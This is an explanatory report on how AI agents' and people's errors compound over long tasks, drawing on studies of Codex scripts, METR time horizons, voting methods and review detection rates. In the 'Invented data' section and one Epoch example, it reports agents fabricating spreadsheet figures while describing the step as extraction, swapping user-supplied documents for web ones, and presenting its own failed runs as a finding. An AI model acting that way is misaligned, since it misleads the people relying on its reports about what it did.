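Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, used a statistics competition from 2016 to measure how large errors are and how much they vary. Contestants had to write one program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Contestants worked from a detailed description and never saw the data.

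Perrett and colleagues gave the same description to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI programming model, and had it write 20 scripts independently. They compared these with nine entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians and nine more that the organisers had put together afterwards from the best methods. The main measure was the root mean squared error:

error of a script = √ of the average, over all datasets, of [(estimate − true effect) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome]²

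Squaring gives large errors extra weight. The result is in standard deviations of the outcome, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

| Codex scripts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Existing software package | Similar to mid-ranking human entries |
| 4 | Weighting method programmed from scratch | Clearly worse than the human experts |
| 5 | Weighting method programmed from scratch | Errors of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion |
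| 3 | Various | Did not run |

The 17 Codex scripts that ran had a mean error of about 19 billion standard deviations. That mean isn't representative of any of them, so the spread is more informative. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.029 for the human entries and 58 billion for the Codex scripts. Without the two worst scripts, the Codex figure was still 709.

All eight scripts that used the package gave reasonable estimates, but five of the nine working scripts with a home-made weighting method failed catastrophically. Such methods divide by an estimated probability, so a bad estimate near zero can make the result enormous. A manager could have avoided the worst failures by telling Codex to use the package. Perrett and colleagues reply that such instructions require expertise in statistics, so a good result would partly reflect the skill of whoever wrote them.

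The largest errors are the easiest to notice, since nobody would believe that a treatment changed an outcome by billions of standard deviations. The script with an error of 3.07 could do more harm, because someone without statistical training could easily accept its results. Its average error was −2.8, almost as large, which means it underestimated the effect by a similar amount in most of the datasets.

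Codex also expressed uncertainty poorly. A program should give a range with each estimate, and 95% of these ranges should contain the true value. Nearly all the Codex scripts and many human entries fell short of 95%. One script came close, but only because its ranges were tens of billions of standard deviations wide.

The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because each team presumably submitted the program it thought would do best, whereas the Codex scripts were unselected first attempts. Comparing several scripts before using one would probably have exposed the most extreme results. But a company that runs an agent once and uses whatever it produces risks getting one of them, and by these figures its chance of getting a competitive script was 40%.

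The ultrasound study shows a milder version of the same problem. The assistant's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across reports, compared with 6.9 for gpt-oss:20b. On a few reports the model's accuracy fell below 65%, which means at least 65 wrong fields. Unusual formatting caused some of these failures, and others came from reports with many negative or conditional findings, such as a statement that something was absent.

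Li and colleagues suggest that a smaller model with a narrower spread may sometimes be more practical, because its errors are easier to plan for. In their data, a smaller model would be a poor choice, because the better of the two tested made about 36 errors per report, ten more than gpt-oss:20b, and its standard deviation was still 4.6 points.

### Invented data

A success rate does not distinguish an agent that stops and admits a problem from one that hides it with invented data. Wang and colleagues describe a task that required copying figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which was trivial for the freelancers. One agent could not read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning this.

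A manager who read only the agent's list of steps would not have found the problem either. The agent described one step as extracting data from the receipts it had just viewed, when it had actually typed in invented entries.

In another task, an agent had trouble reading company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for company reports and used those instead. This may do little harm when the documents are public, but a search for a company's private accounts could only return the wrong documents.

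Wang and colleagues suspect that training encourages this behaviour by rewarding agents for producing an output without checking how they got it. That fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that scoring rewards guesses, though the experiment did not examine how either agent was trained. The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper gives examples of fabrication but no rate for agents or freelancers, so it shows that agents invent data in realistic office work, but not how often, or how much more often than people.

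The agent completed the bill task correctly when the researchers gave it a description of how a person had done the task, viewing one bill at a time and combining the figures at the end. A similar description did not help an agent that had failed to navigate a set of folders, probably because that agent already had the right plan but couldn't carry it out.

### Where people and models fail

In the ultrasound study, the model was most accurate on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%) and least accurate on free text (80.0%) and categories (77.3%). To fill in a category, it had to recognise negation and match different medical terms to a fixed list. Most of its errors broke data-entry rules, and few came from misinterpreting the medical content. A common error was to read the three dimensions of a nodule correctly but not enter them in three separate fields.

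The ranking of the field types is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Each report had only two date fields, so 97.3% corresponds to about three errors in 98 dates. The figures by type also don't fit the reported overall accuracy of 86%. Categories made up 157 of the 185 fields, so 77.3% accuracy on them would limit overall accuracy to about 81%. The researchers may have scored the types differently or used only some of the fields.

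It is plausible that the model beat the assistant on dates and numbers, even though the assistant was far better overall. At the reported accuracies, the model made about half an error per report across the eight date and number fields. The assistant made about three errors per report overall, so the model did better on those eight fields if they contained more than about a sixth of the assistant's errors.

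Such differences are useful when one worker checks the other. If the assistant's and the model's errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.2% of fields. Comparing their answers would flag about 28 fields per report for review and leave, on average, less than one undetected error. More errors would go undetected if the same ambiguous sentences confused both.

People and agents can also split a task. Manus failed one data-analysis task because it could not find the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took a person working alone. The gain depended on knowing in advance which step the agent would fail.

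### Human projection

Most people predict whether an AI will succeed at a task by asking what a person would find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. They tested it with their mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT's results were not reliably related to how hard the problems were for people. They paid 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person would solve a problem and 911 to predict whether ChatGPT would.

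Suppose 20% of people fail one problem and 80% fail another. On average, participants expected a person's chance of success to be about 39 percentage points lower on the harder problem, and ChatGPT's to be about 19 points lower. They should have expected almost no drop for ChatGPT, because its success rate hardly depended on how difficult people found a problem.

Participants also drew the wrong conclusions from single results. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more when it failed a problem that people find easy than when it failed a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. This is sensible with people, because someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at algebra too. But ChatGPT's failure on an easy problem was a weak predictor of how it would do on harder ones.

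Another experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result of each decision. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, for an average success rate of 72%.

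Even after 60 results, only 55% of participants chose the best policy when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, and 34% gave the AI every task. When the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral black box, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it every task. In this experiment, using the AI for everything lowered the success rate by only six points compared with the best policy. Using people for everything, which looks more cautious, would have lowered it by more than 21 points.

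Strange errors can also make people less willing to use a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot, which was highly accurate overall, had answered the wrong question. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it and advice on baby food are both useless, but the baby food advice seems much odder. Of the parents who saw the odder kind of error, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the less odd kind, although other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

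ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current models would probably solve nearly all of the school problems. But the experiments measured how people reason about AI, which is likely to change more slowly than the models. A manager who sees an agent solve a hard math problem may still assume it can handle a folder of scanned bills.

### How far newer models change the results

AI companies have since replaced almost all of the models in these comparisons, and newer models can perform much better. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that a paid professional has already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators then judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best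 success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Fable 5 took the lead. The failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 83.9%, even though the success rate rose more than sixfold.

OpenAI's GDPval test also compares AI output with the work of professionals. GPT-5.2 performed at or above the human level on it 74.9% of the time, according to Perrett and colleagues, whereas the newer GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The tasks probably account for most of the gap, since the index covers whole projects and much of the work is visual. A claim that AI works at a professional level therefore means little unless the tasks are listed.

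The research group Epoch AI tested newer models on its own work. Six models each attempted 11 tasks once, such as designing graphics and planning research, with about as much background information as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

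A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's 100% mark is a standard rather than a measured human score, so employees' first drafts might also fall short of it. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the average score low even as the models take over more of the work.

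The kind of error is changing too. Mollick (2026), who used the model before its launch, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. One of Epoch's examples fits that description. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The figures were real, so checking them against the data would not have revealed that the conclusion was wrong.

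Newer models have caught up with people on some tests of unfamiliar problems. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring new environments. This measures wasted actions rather than wrong answers, but an agent that needs fewer actions has fewer chances to make a mistake.

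The gap remains wide in some longer tasks. In the strategy game Slay the Spire, a player makes many choices in sequence, and an early mistake can ruin a run much later. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20% of its runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

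## How errors add up over long tasks

An error rate that looks harmless on one step can make a long task likely to fail. In the simplest model, every step has the same chance p of being wrong, errors occur independently, and one wrong step spoils the whole task. The first step then has to be right, and the second, and so on to the last, so a task of n steps succeeds with probability:

(1 − p)^n

At a 1% error rate per step, a worker completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. The table gives the results for other error rates and numbers of steps.

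| Error rate per step | Success over 25 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 | 10 |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 | 1 |
| 3% | 47% | 5% | Practically 0 | 23 | None |

The last two columns come from solving the formula for n, which gives n = ln(target) ÷ ln(1 − p). Requiring 99% success instead of 50% shortens the longest feasible task by a factor of 69, whatever the error rate. An agent that completes 700-step tasks half the time can therefore complete tasks of only about ten steps 99% of the time.

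The expected number of errors, n × p, is enough for a quick estimate of the chance of a perfect result. That chance is about 37% with one expected error, 14% with two and 5% with three. The draft of the market report with 50 claims has a 61% chance of containing no false claims if the error rate is 1% per claim, and a 13% chance if it is 4%.

Panko applies the same arithmetic to spreadsheets, where the final figure often depends on a chain of formulas. At the 3.9% error rate from the laboratory experiments, a chain of 17 cells is about as likely to be wrong as right.

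Every assumption in this model is false to some degree. Relaxing them can change the result more than replacing one worker with another.

### Recovery

If the worker corrects a share r of errors before they do damage, the effective error rate per step falls from p to p(1 − r). A worker who makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors has an effective rate of 0.1%. That raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%, and the length of task the worker has a 50% chance of completing from 69 steps to 693.

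Correcting errors can matter more than avoiding them. Someone who errs on 3% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors finishes 100 steps with no uncorrected errors 74% of the time, compared with 61% for someone who errs on 1% of steps and corrects half of the errors.

Rechecking can also do harm. Suppose the worker with 90% recovery also introduces errors into 0.5% of the steps that were right. The effective error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and success over 100 steps drops from 90% to 55%.

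The spreadsheet experiments give a rough idea of how many of their own errors people correct. Between 11% and 21% of cells were wrong at entry, compared with 3.9% in finished work. If the groups were comparable, people corrected between about two thirds and four fifths of their errors. For a chain of 20 cells, the chance of a correct result would then be 45%, compared with at most 10% without the corrections.

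Agents seem to recover poorly from errors without outside feedback. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, and found that they rarely recovered after a first error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it without outside information. A programming agent often has such information, because faulty code fails a test or stops running, but an agent writing a market report gets no error message when a figure is wrong.

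### Clusters, changing rates and harmless errors

At the same overall error rate, clustered errors spoil fewer tasks than independent ones. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, but the errors come in runs of ten, as when someone copies a bad formula down a column. A run then starts at one step in a thousand, so about 90% of 100-step tasks contain no error, and the rest contain many.

Audits by Powell and colleagues suggest that errors in real spreadsheets cluster more than this. Their 50 spreadsheets averaged about 5,400 formulas, of which 0.87% gave a wrong result, or about 47 per spreadsheet. If those errors were independent, practically no spreadsheet would be free of them, and if they came in groups of ten, about 1% would be. In the follow-up audit, 9 of 25 spreadsheets had no errors, though they may have been smaller and better made than usual.

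An agent's failures can concentrate in particular tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a customer-service test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had the same 61% chance, the model would succeed on all eight attempts at a task only 2% of the time. It did so 25% of the time, so some tasks must have been reliably easy for it and others much harder. Running an agent again helps if it first failed by chance, but not if it can't do the task.

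The error rate can also change during a task. If it rises steadily from 0.5% at the start to 1.5% at the end of 100 steps, the chance of success is still about 37%, because the expected number of errors is still one. But a short test would overstate that chance. The first 25 steps would succeed 86% of the time, and extrapolating from them would give a 53% chance of completing all 100.

Many tasks can still succeed with a few errors. At a 1% error rate per step, 37% of 100-step tasks have no errors, but 74% have at most one and 92% have at most two. The last two figures are relevant to a task like writing a report, where a wrong minor detail does little harm, but not to a bank transfer, where one wrong digit in the account number makes the task fail.

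### What counts as a step

The formula also depends on what counts as a step, and there is no natural definition. Writing a paragraph could be one step, five steps if each sentence counts, or a hundred if each word does. If an analyst divides a ten-step task into 100 smaller steps but keeps the same 1% error rate per step, predicted success falls from 90% to 37%, although the task hasn't changed. Keeping the prediction the same would require an error rate of about 0.1% per small step. An error rate measured on one kind of step therefore can't be applied to another.

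*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. By its count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. Under this definition, repeating the same failed action 50 times doesn't count as doing a 50-step task.

Safety engineers have a related problem with accidents that happen only if several human actions fail together. Suppose an accident happens only if an operator misses an alarm, a supervisor fails to notice, and the crew skips a backup procedure. If each failure has a probability of 0.01, multiplying them gives a combined probability of one in a million. An analyst who splits the same response into five actions, each with the same failure probability, gets one in ten billion, even though the plant is no safer.

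Such totals are unrealistically low because one cause, such as a misleading gauge or an exhausted crew, can make every action fail at once. The NRC's guidance on good practice therefore suggests that estimates of the combined probability of the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about one in 100,000.

If an agent rechecks its work three times and each check catches 90% of the remaining errors, only one in a thousand of the original errors is left. But if the agent misunderstood the instructions at the start, all three checks will probably miss the same errors.

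### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, which avoids counting steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. An agent then tries each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length and finds the lengths at which the curve gives 50% and 80% success.

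A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not cover every two-hour job, because the professionals had no prior knowledge of the project. It is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

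*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models, such as o3, was about 110 minutes and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But METR had few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

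METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update added much longer tasks, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure presumably assumes a 50% success rate.

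The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

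Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from a general index of AI capabilities to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

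These tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can check the answer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter than the 26.7 hours extrapolated from the index.

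That ratio exaggerates the difference between benchmarks and real work, because it compares the best models of the day with the ones in OpenAI's data. When Naam matched the models, the ratio fell to 33. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that an agent can't do at all, such as those that need a file it can't access. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, success would stay below 80% even on the shortest ones, however well the agent did the rest. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

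### Whether the failure rate is constant

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that METR's early results fit a simple rule in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is the basic formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

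Ord's rule, which assumes a constant failure rate, puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but the reported figure is 25. GPT-5's success rate therefore starts to fall on shorter tasks than the rule predicts, but it falls more gradually as tasks get longer. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both reported horizons, gives GPT-5 a 23% chance of completing a ten-hour task, compared with 5% under Ord's rule. For 99% success, the curve gives a task length of about half a minute, while Ord's rule gives two minutes. Neither 99% figure is a measurement, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of curve matters to someone who needs high reliability.

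Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant failure rate in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, though a constant failure rate would make the longer tasks 15 times as risky. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take, so progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks is a much bigger achievement for AI than progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks.

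Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts would have given mixed results on 97% of the tasks. Most failures in that range therefore depended on which task the agent got rather than on chance.

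This is mostly good news for managers. If a worker fails only on particular kinds of task, a manager can assign that worker other tasks once someone has identified the difficult ones. This wouldn't work if the failures were random, because the worker could fail on any task.

### Tests that count steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The models received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, they were given words from the list and had to look up the numbers and update a running total. Models that were almost perfect on one turn differed greatly in how many turns they lasted.

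Under the formula, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% adds 69 steps to the task length at 50% success, while cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05% adds 693. Scores on a short test would barely change with the second improvement, so a model can look as if it has stopped improving while the tasks it can finish keep getting longer.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, and the model made more errors of its own. Larger models did too, but models that reason before answering mostly did not. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode could carry out more than a thousand steps in one turn.

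Mittal also found that accuracy fell over long runs, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last third. The nine models tested are mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to current agents. In the hardest task, an agent had to follow a chain in which each link became visible only after the agent inspected the one before. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16.

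Mittal concludes that success follows the basic formula, which fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but results on the hidden chain often don't fit it. Qwen2.5-72B followed eight links 87% of the time. At a constant error rate, it would have followed 16 links 76% of the time, but it did so only 13% of the time. When Mittal limited how much of its own history an agent could see, success fell faster as tasks grew, probably because the agent lost information it still needed.

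Mittal's projections for longer tasks have a different problem. They start from an average accuracy of 0.61 per step and give a 42% chance of completing eight steps and a 24% chance of completing 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. Mittal probably projected each case separately and then averaged the results. Suppose half the cases have an accuracy of 0.99 per step and half have 0.23. The average is still 0.61, but the average chance of success is 46% over eight steps and 18% over 100, nearly all of it from the accurate half. An average error rate across easy and hard work therefore can't predict the chance of success on either.

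Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks and concluded that success falls faster than the basic formula predicts. Their averages don't show this:

| Human time for the task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The claim rests on two models that did worse than predicted. For one of them, Khanal and colleagues treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as a short one and raise the short-task success rate to the fourth power. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Four is also a low multiple, since even a 30-minute task takes six times as long as a five-minute one. With a higher multiple, the predictions would be lower and those eight would beat them by more.

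Part of the decline occurred because the longer tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. Errors from earlier parts of the task can't explain a failure in the first part, though Khanal and colleagues see the increase as a sign that one error leads to another.

The time a person needs for a task was also a poor measure of how much an agent had to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, such as opening or writing a file, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. With partial credit for unfinished work, average scores in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing they fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

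Agents can also make different kinds of errors on longer tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, bad plans and forgotten instructions became the main causes of failure. An AI judge classified most of the failures, and people checked its work on only 40 runs, so the exact mix is uncertain. Still, an agent has little chance to forget an instruction during a short task, so an error rate measured on short tasks will leave out some of the errors that matter on long ones.

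### Splitting and voting

Making several attempts at each step can reduce the error rate almost to nothing if the steps are simple enough. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model.

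MAKER used fresh copies of the model for every move and showed each copy only the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow. No copy could lose track of a long history or repeat mistakes from it. For each move, the system collected answers from these copies until one answer led by a set number of votes, k. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from confused reasoning.

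If each vote is wrong with probability p, votes are independent and all wrong votes agree, the wrong answer wins with probability:

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With a 1% error rate and a lead of three votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in a million. That still gives only a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Each move requires at least three or four calls to the model, so the whole puzzle takes millions of calls.

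Voting works only if the errors are independent. If the model consistently chose the wrong move in one position in 10,000, the puzzle would contain about a hundred such positions, and more votes would only confirm the mistakes. MAKER's success shows that such positions were extremely rare or absent in this puzzle, but GPT-5's record on METR's tasks suggests that models do make consistent errors on other work.

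The puzzle was also easy to split, because its rules are fixed, the strategy was known and each move depends only on the current position. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many workers could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Nobody can list the steps of such a task in advance, so voting can catch errors in parts of it but not in the choice of what to do next.

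Plenty of office work can be split into small, separate jobs, though. For example, an agent can extract each field from a record or check each citation separately, and repeat any job where its answers differ.

### Why people finish long projects

People with error rates of around 1% build bridges, write books and run companies, though the basic formula suggests they couldn't. At that rate, a project with 10,000 actions would contain about 100 errors. To have a 90% chance of removing them all, people would need to correct about 99.9% of them, far more than the two thirds to four fifths suggested by the spreadsheet experiments.

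People finish projects without removing all the errors. The audited spreadsheets, for example, were in use despite their errors, some of which did not change any result.

Errors that matter often show up later, when a part doesn't fit or an account doesn't balance. The worker then goes back and corrects something that looked fine at the time. Workers are therefore more likely to recover from errors with visible effects, although Powell and colleagues found that even a very large error can stay hidden.

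METR's data offer some support for this explanation. Ord noted that people's success on its tasks fell more slowly with length than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. But people also failed at times, and on some tasks no person succeeded. METR calculates human times from successful attempts only, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed ones would raise the AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

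Human projects also take a long time, which gives errors a chance to surface. An agent may do in an afternoon what takes a team three months, and so finish before a supplier can query an order or a bank statement can show that a payment went to the wrong account. Even if the agent has the same error rate as the team and is as good at correcting the errors it knows about, it could therefore leave more errors in the finished work. Pausing it to wait for outside feedback, such as after a first small order, would recover some of that feedback but give up some of the speed.

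## How many errors review catches

Most organisations don't wait for a supplier or a bank statement to expose an error. They have someone check the work before it goes out. If a worker gets a share p of items wrong and a reviewer finds and corrects a share d of those errors, the escaped error rate is:

p × (1 − d)

Safety engineers use the same calculation. In *P-203*, a training course for the NRC, Boring and Gertman (2016) multiply the chance of an error by the chance that nobody catches it.

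Detection matters as much as accuracy, because the share of items left wrong is the worker's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. If a worker errs on 3% of items and a reviewer finds 60% of the errors, 1.2% of items are still wrong. That is more than the 1% left by an unreviewed worker who errs on 1% of items. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% halves the errors that remain, and so does halving the worker's error rate.

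If each of the market report's 50 claims has a 4% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who finds 60% of errors raises the chance of an error-free report from 13% to 45%. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the same reviewer raises it from 61% to 82%. At the 4% rate, the reviewer would have to find 99.5% of errors for 99% of such reports to be error-free.

### Detection rates

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Most of the rates in the table come from Panko's 2016 review. The rate for unplanted spreadsheet errors comes from *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, in which students inspected spreadsheets that other students had built.

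| Errors | Reviewers | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple spelling errors | One proofreader | 81% |
| More complex spelling errors | One proofreader | 66% |
| Spreadsheet errors, nine experiments | Mostly one person | 60% |
| Unplanted spreadsheet errors | One person | 56% |
| Spreadsheet errors, 1999 experiment | One person | 63% |
| Spreadsheet errors, 1999 experiment | Team of three | 83% |
| Faults in program code | One inspector | 20% to 40% |
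| Faults in program code | Team | 60% to 80% |

The share of errors that a single code inspector catches is uncertain. Panko's 2008 paper puts it at 40% to 60%, but the 2016 review gives a lower range, and he doesn't explain the change. The lower range is easier to trace to its sources, because the 2016 review cites experiments published between 1978 and 1997, while the 2008 paper cites only an earlier review of his own. The two ranges may therefore come from different selections of studies.

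The detection rate assumed for a single inspector affects how much a team seems to add. If each inspector finds 30% of faults and they miss faults independently, three will find 66%, which is within the measured range for teams. If each finds 50%, three should find 88%, which is more than real teams find.

Detection rates also vary widely between kinds of error. Panko describes an experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Three of the errors had detection rates below 10%, half had rates below 40%, and no developer found all 14. Panko's 2008 paper gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, such as leaving out a cost. The student inspectors showed a smaller gap in the same direction, finding 69% of the errors in carrying out a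 plan and 48% of the errors in the plan itself.

Review therefore changes the mix of errors as well as their number. Suppose a draft has 60 slips, 30 wrong formulas and ten modelling errors, and reviewers find 90% of the slips, half of the wrong formulas and none of the modelling errors. The reviewed version still has six slips, 15 wrong formulas and all ten modelling errors, so modelling errors have risen from a tenth of all errors to about a third.

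These rates all come from errors that people made or planted. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of an agent's errors, because a language model rarely misspells a word and the references it fabricates look real. An agent can also misinterpret results, as when GPT-6 Astra presented failed test runs as a finding, and reviewers miss errors of interpretation most often.

Hiring more experienced reviewers may not help much. Panko cites an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but found no more errors. Slowing down is more promising. Inspectors get the best results when they cover only about 100 lines of code an hour and stop after about an hour, because detection drops sharply in longer sessions. At that speed, a team of three would need 60 person-hours to inspect 2,000 lines, which an agent might write in an afternoon. A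 company that delegates the writing must therefore either shift most of the work to its reviewers or inspect faster and accept a lower detection rate.

### Why a second check adds less than expected

If two checks each miss 1% of errors, multiplying the rates suggests that one error in 10,000 gets past both. This is true only if the second check is no worse at catching the errors that the first one missed. Usually it is worse, and THERP and SPAR-H use the same formulas to estimate by how much. In the table, N is the chance that the second check would fail by itself. The last column assumes that the first check also fails 1% of the time.

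| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails if the first did | Result for N = 0.01 | Both checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 6.0% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 15.1% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

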